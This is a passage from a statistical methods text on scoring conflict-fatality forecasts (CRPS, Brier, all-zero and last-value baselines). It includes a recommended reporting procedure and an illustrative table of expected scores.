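$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \hat{\gamma}_j ,$$

where $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between score differences $j$ months apart. The VIEWS challenge has forecasts up to 14 months ahead, which requires covariances for gaps of up to 13 months. No two months in a single test year are that far apart.

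The simplest alternative is to treat each test year as one observation. The main tree model's average advantage over the all-zero forecast is then 0.013 on the CRPS, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.016. Its advantage over the benchmark that pools a cell's past year with its neighbours' is 0.012, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.025. The model beat this benchmark in all six years, but half of the total advantage comes from 2023, when the benchmark still included the extreme count of October 2022. Six years is also a small sample, and the years are not fully independent because some wars last several years.

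With more data, analysts can resample whole conflicts or whole country-years, keeping all their cells and months together, and recalculate the difference each time. The result is still unreliable if one conflict accounts for most of the score.

Hegre and colleagues planned to give the live forecasts for 2024–25 about as much weight as the six test years together. One extreme month in the live year could therefore influence the final ranking as much as six such months across the test years.

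### A procedure for reporting results

1. State whether the forecast is a mean, a median, a probability or a full distribution, and choose a score that suits it. Give the number of months between the last data and the month being forecast.
2. Count the baseline's zeros by cause: an empty latest month or window, rounding, missing records, or a blank that software filled with 0.
3. Report regions without usable history separately, and state the fallback rule.
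4. Score occurrence and size separately, for example with the Brier score for any event and the CRPS for the count.
5. Include the all-zero forecast beside the strongest simple baseline.
6. Divide the results by prior history, and give totals or percentages as well as averages.
7. Show the results with and without the largest events, or with a cap.
8. Give an interval for each difference that respects clustering in time and space.

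The table applies this to the 10,000 regions described earlier, plus 20 new districts, two of which follow the example series. The model is given the chance of an event in each group and the distribution of sizes, but it can't distinguish permanently empty regions from other long-quiet ones. All scores are expected totals for one month, using forecasts made one month ahead.

| Group | Regions | Brier, all-zero | Brier, last value | Brier, model | CRPS, all-zero | CRPS, last value | CRPS, model |
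|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the latest month | 20 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 192 | 310 | 143 |
| Latest month empty, events in the past year | 34 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Past year empty | 9,946 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| All regions with history | 10,000 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 240 | 358 | 191 |
| The same, with counts capped at 5 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 60 | 56 | 34 |
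| No history | 20 | 0.4 | none | 0.4 | 4.8 | none | 4.8 |

These are expected values, so they have no intervals, but a table of real results should include intervals. The last-value forecast is zero in 9,980 regions because their latest month was empty. Software that fills blanks with zeros would add 20 more for the new districts, where the table shows "none".

The last-value forecast is much better than the all-zero forecast at predicting whether events will occur, but its CRPS is 49% worse. When counts are capped at 5, its CRPS is slightly better, so its poor result comes from repeating large counts (the 50s). The model's total CRPS is 20% lower than the all-zero forecast's, and about 99% of that gain comes from the 20 regions that already had events in the latest month.
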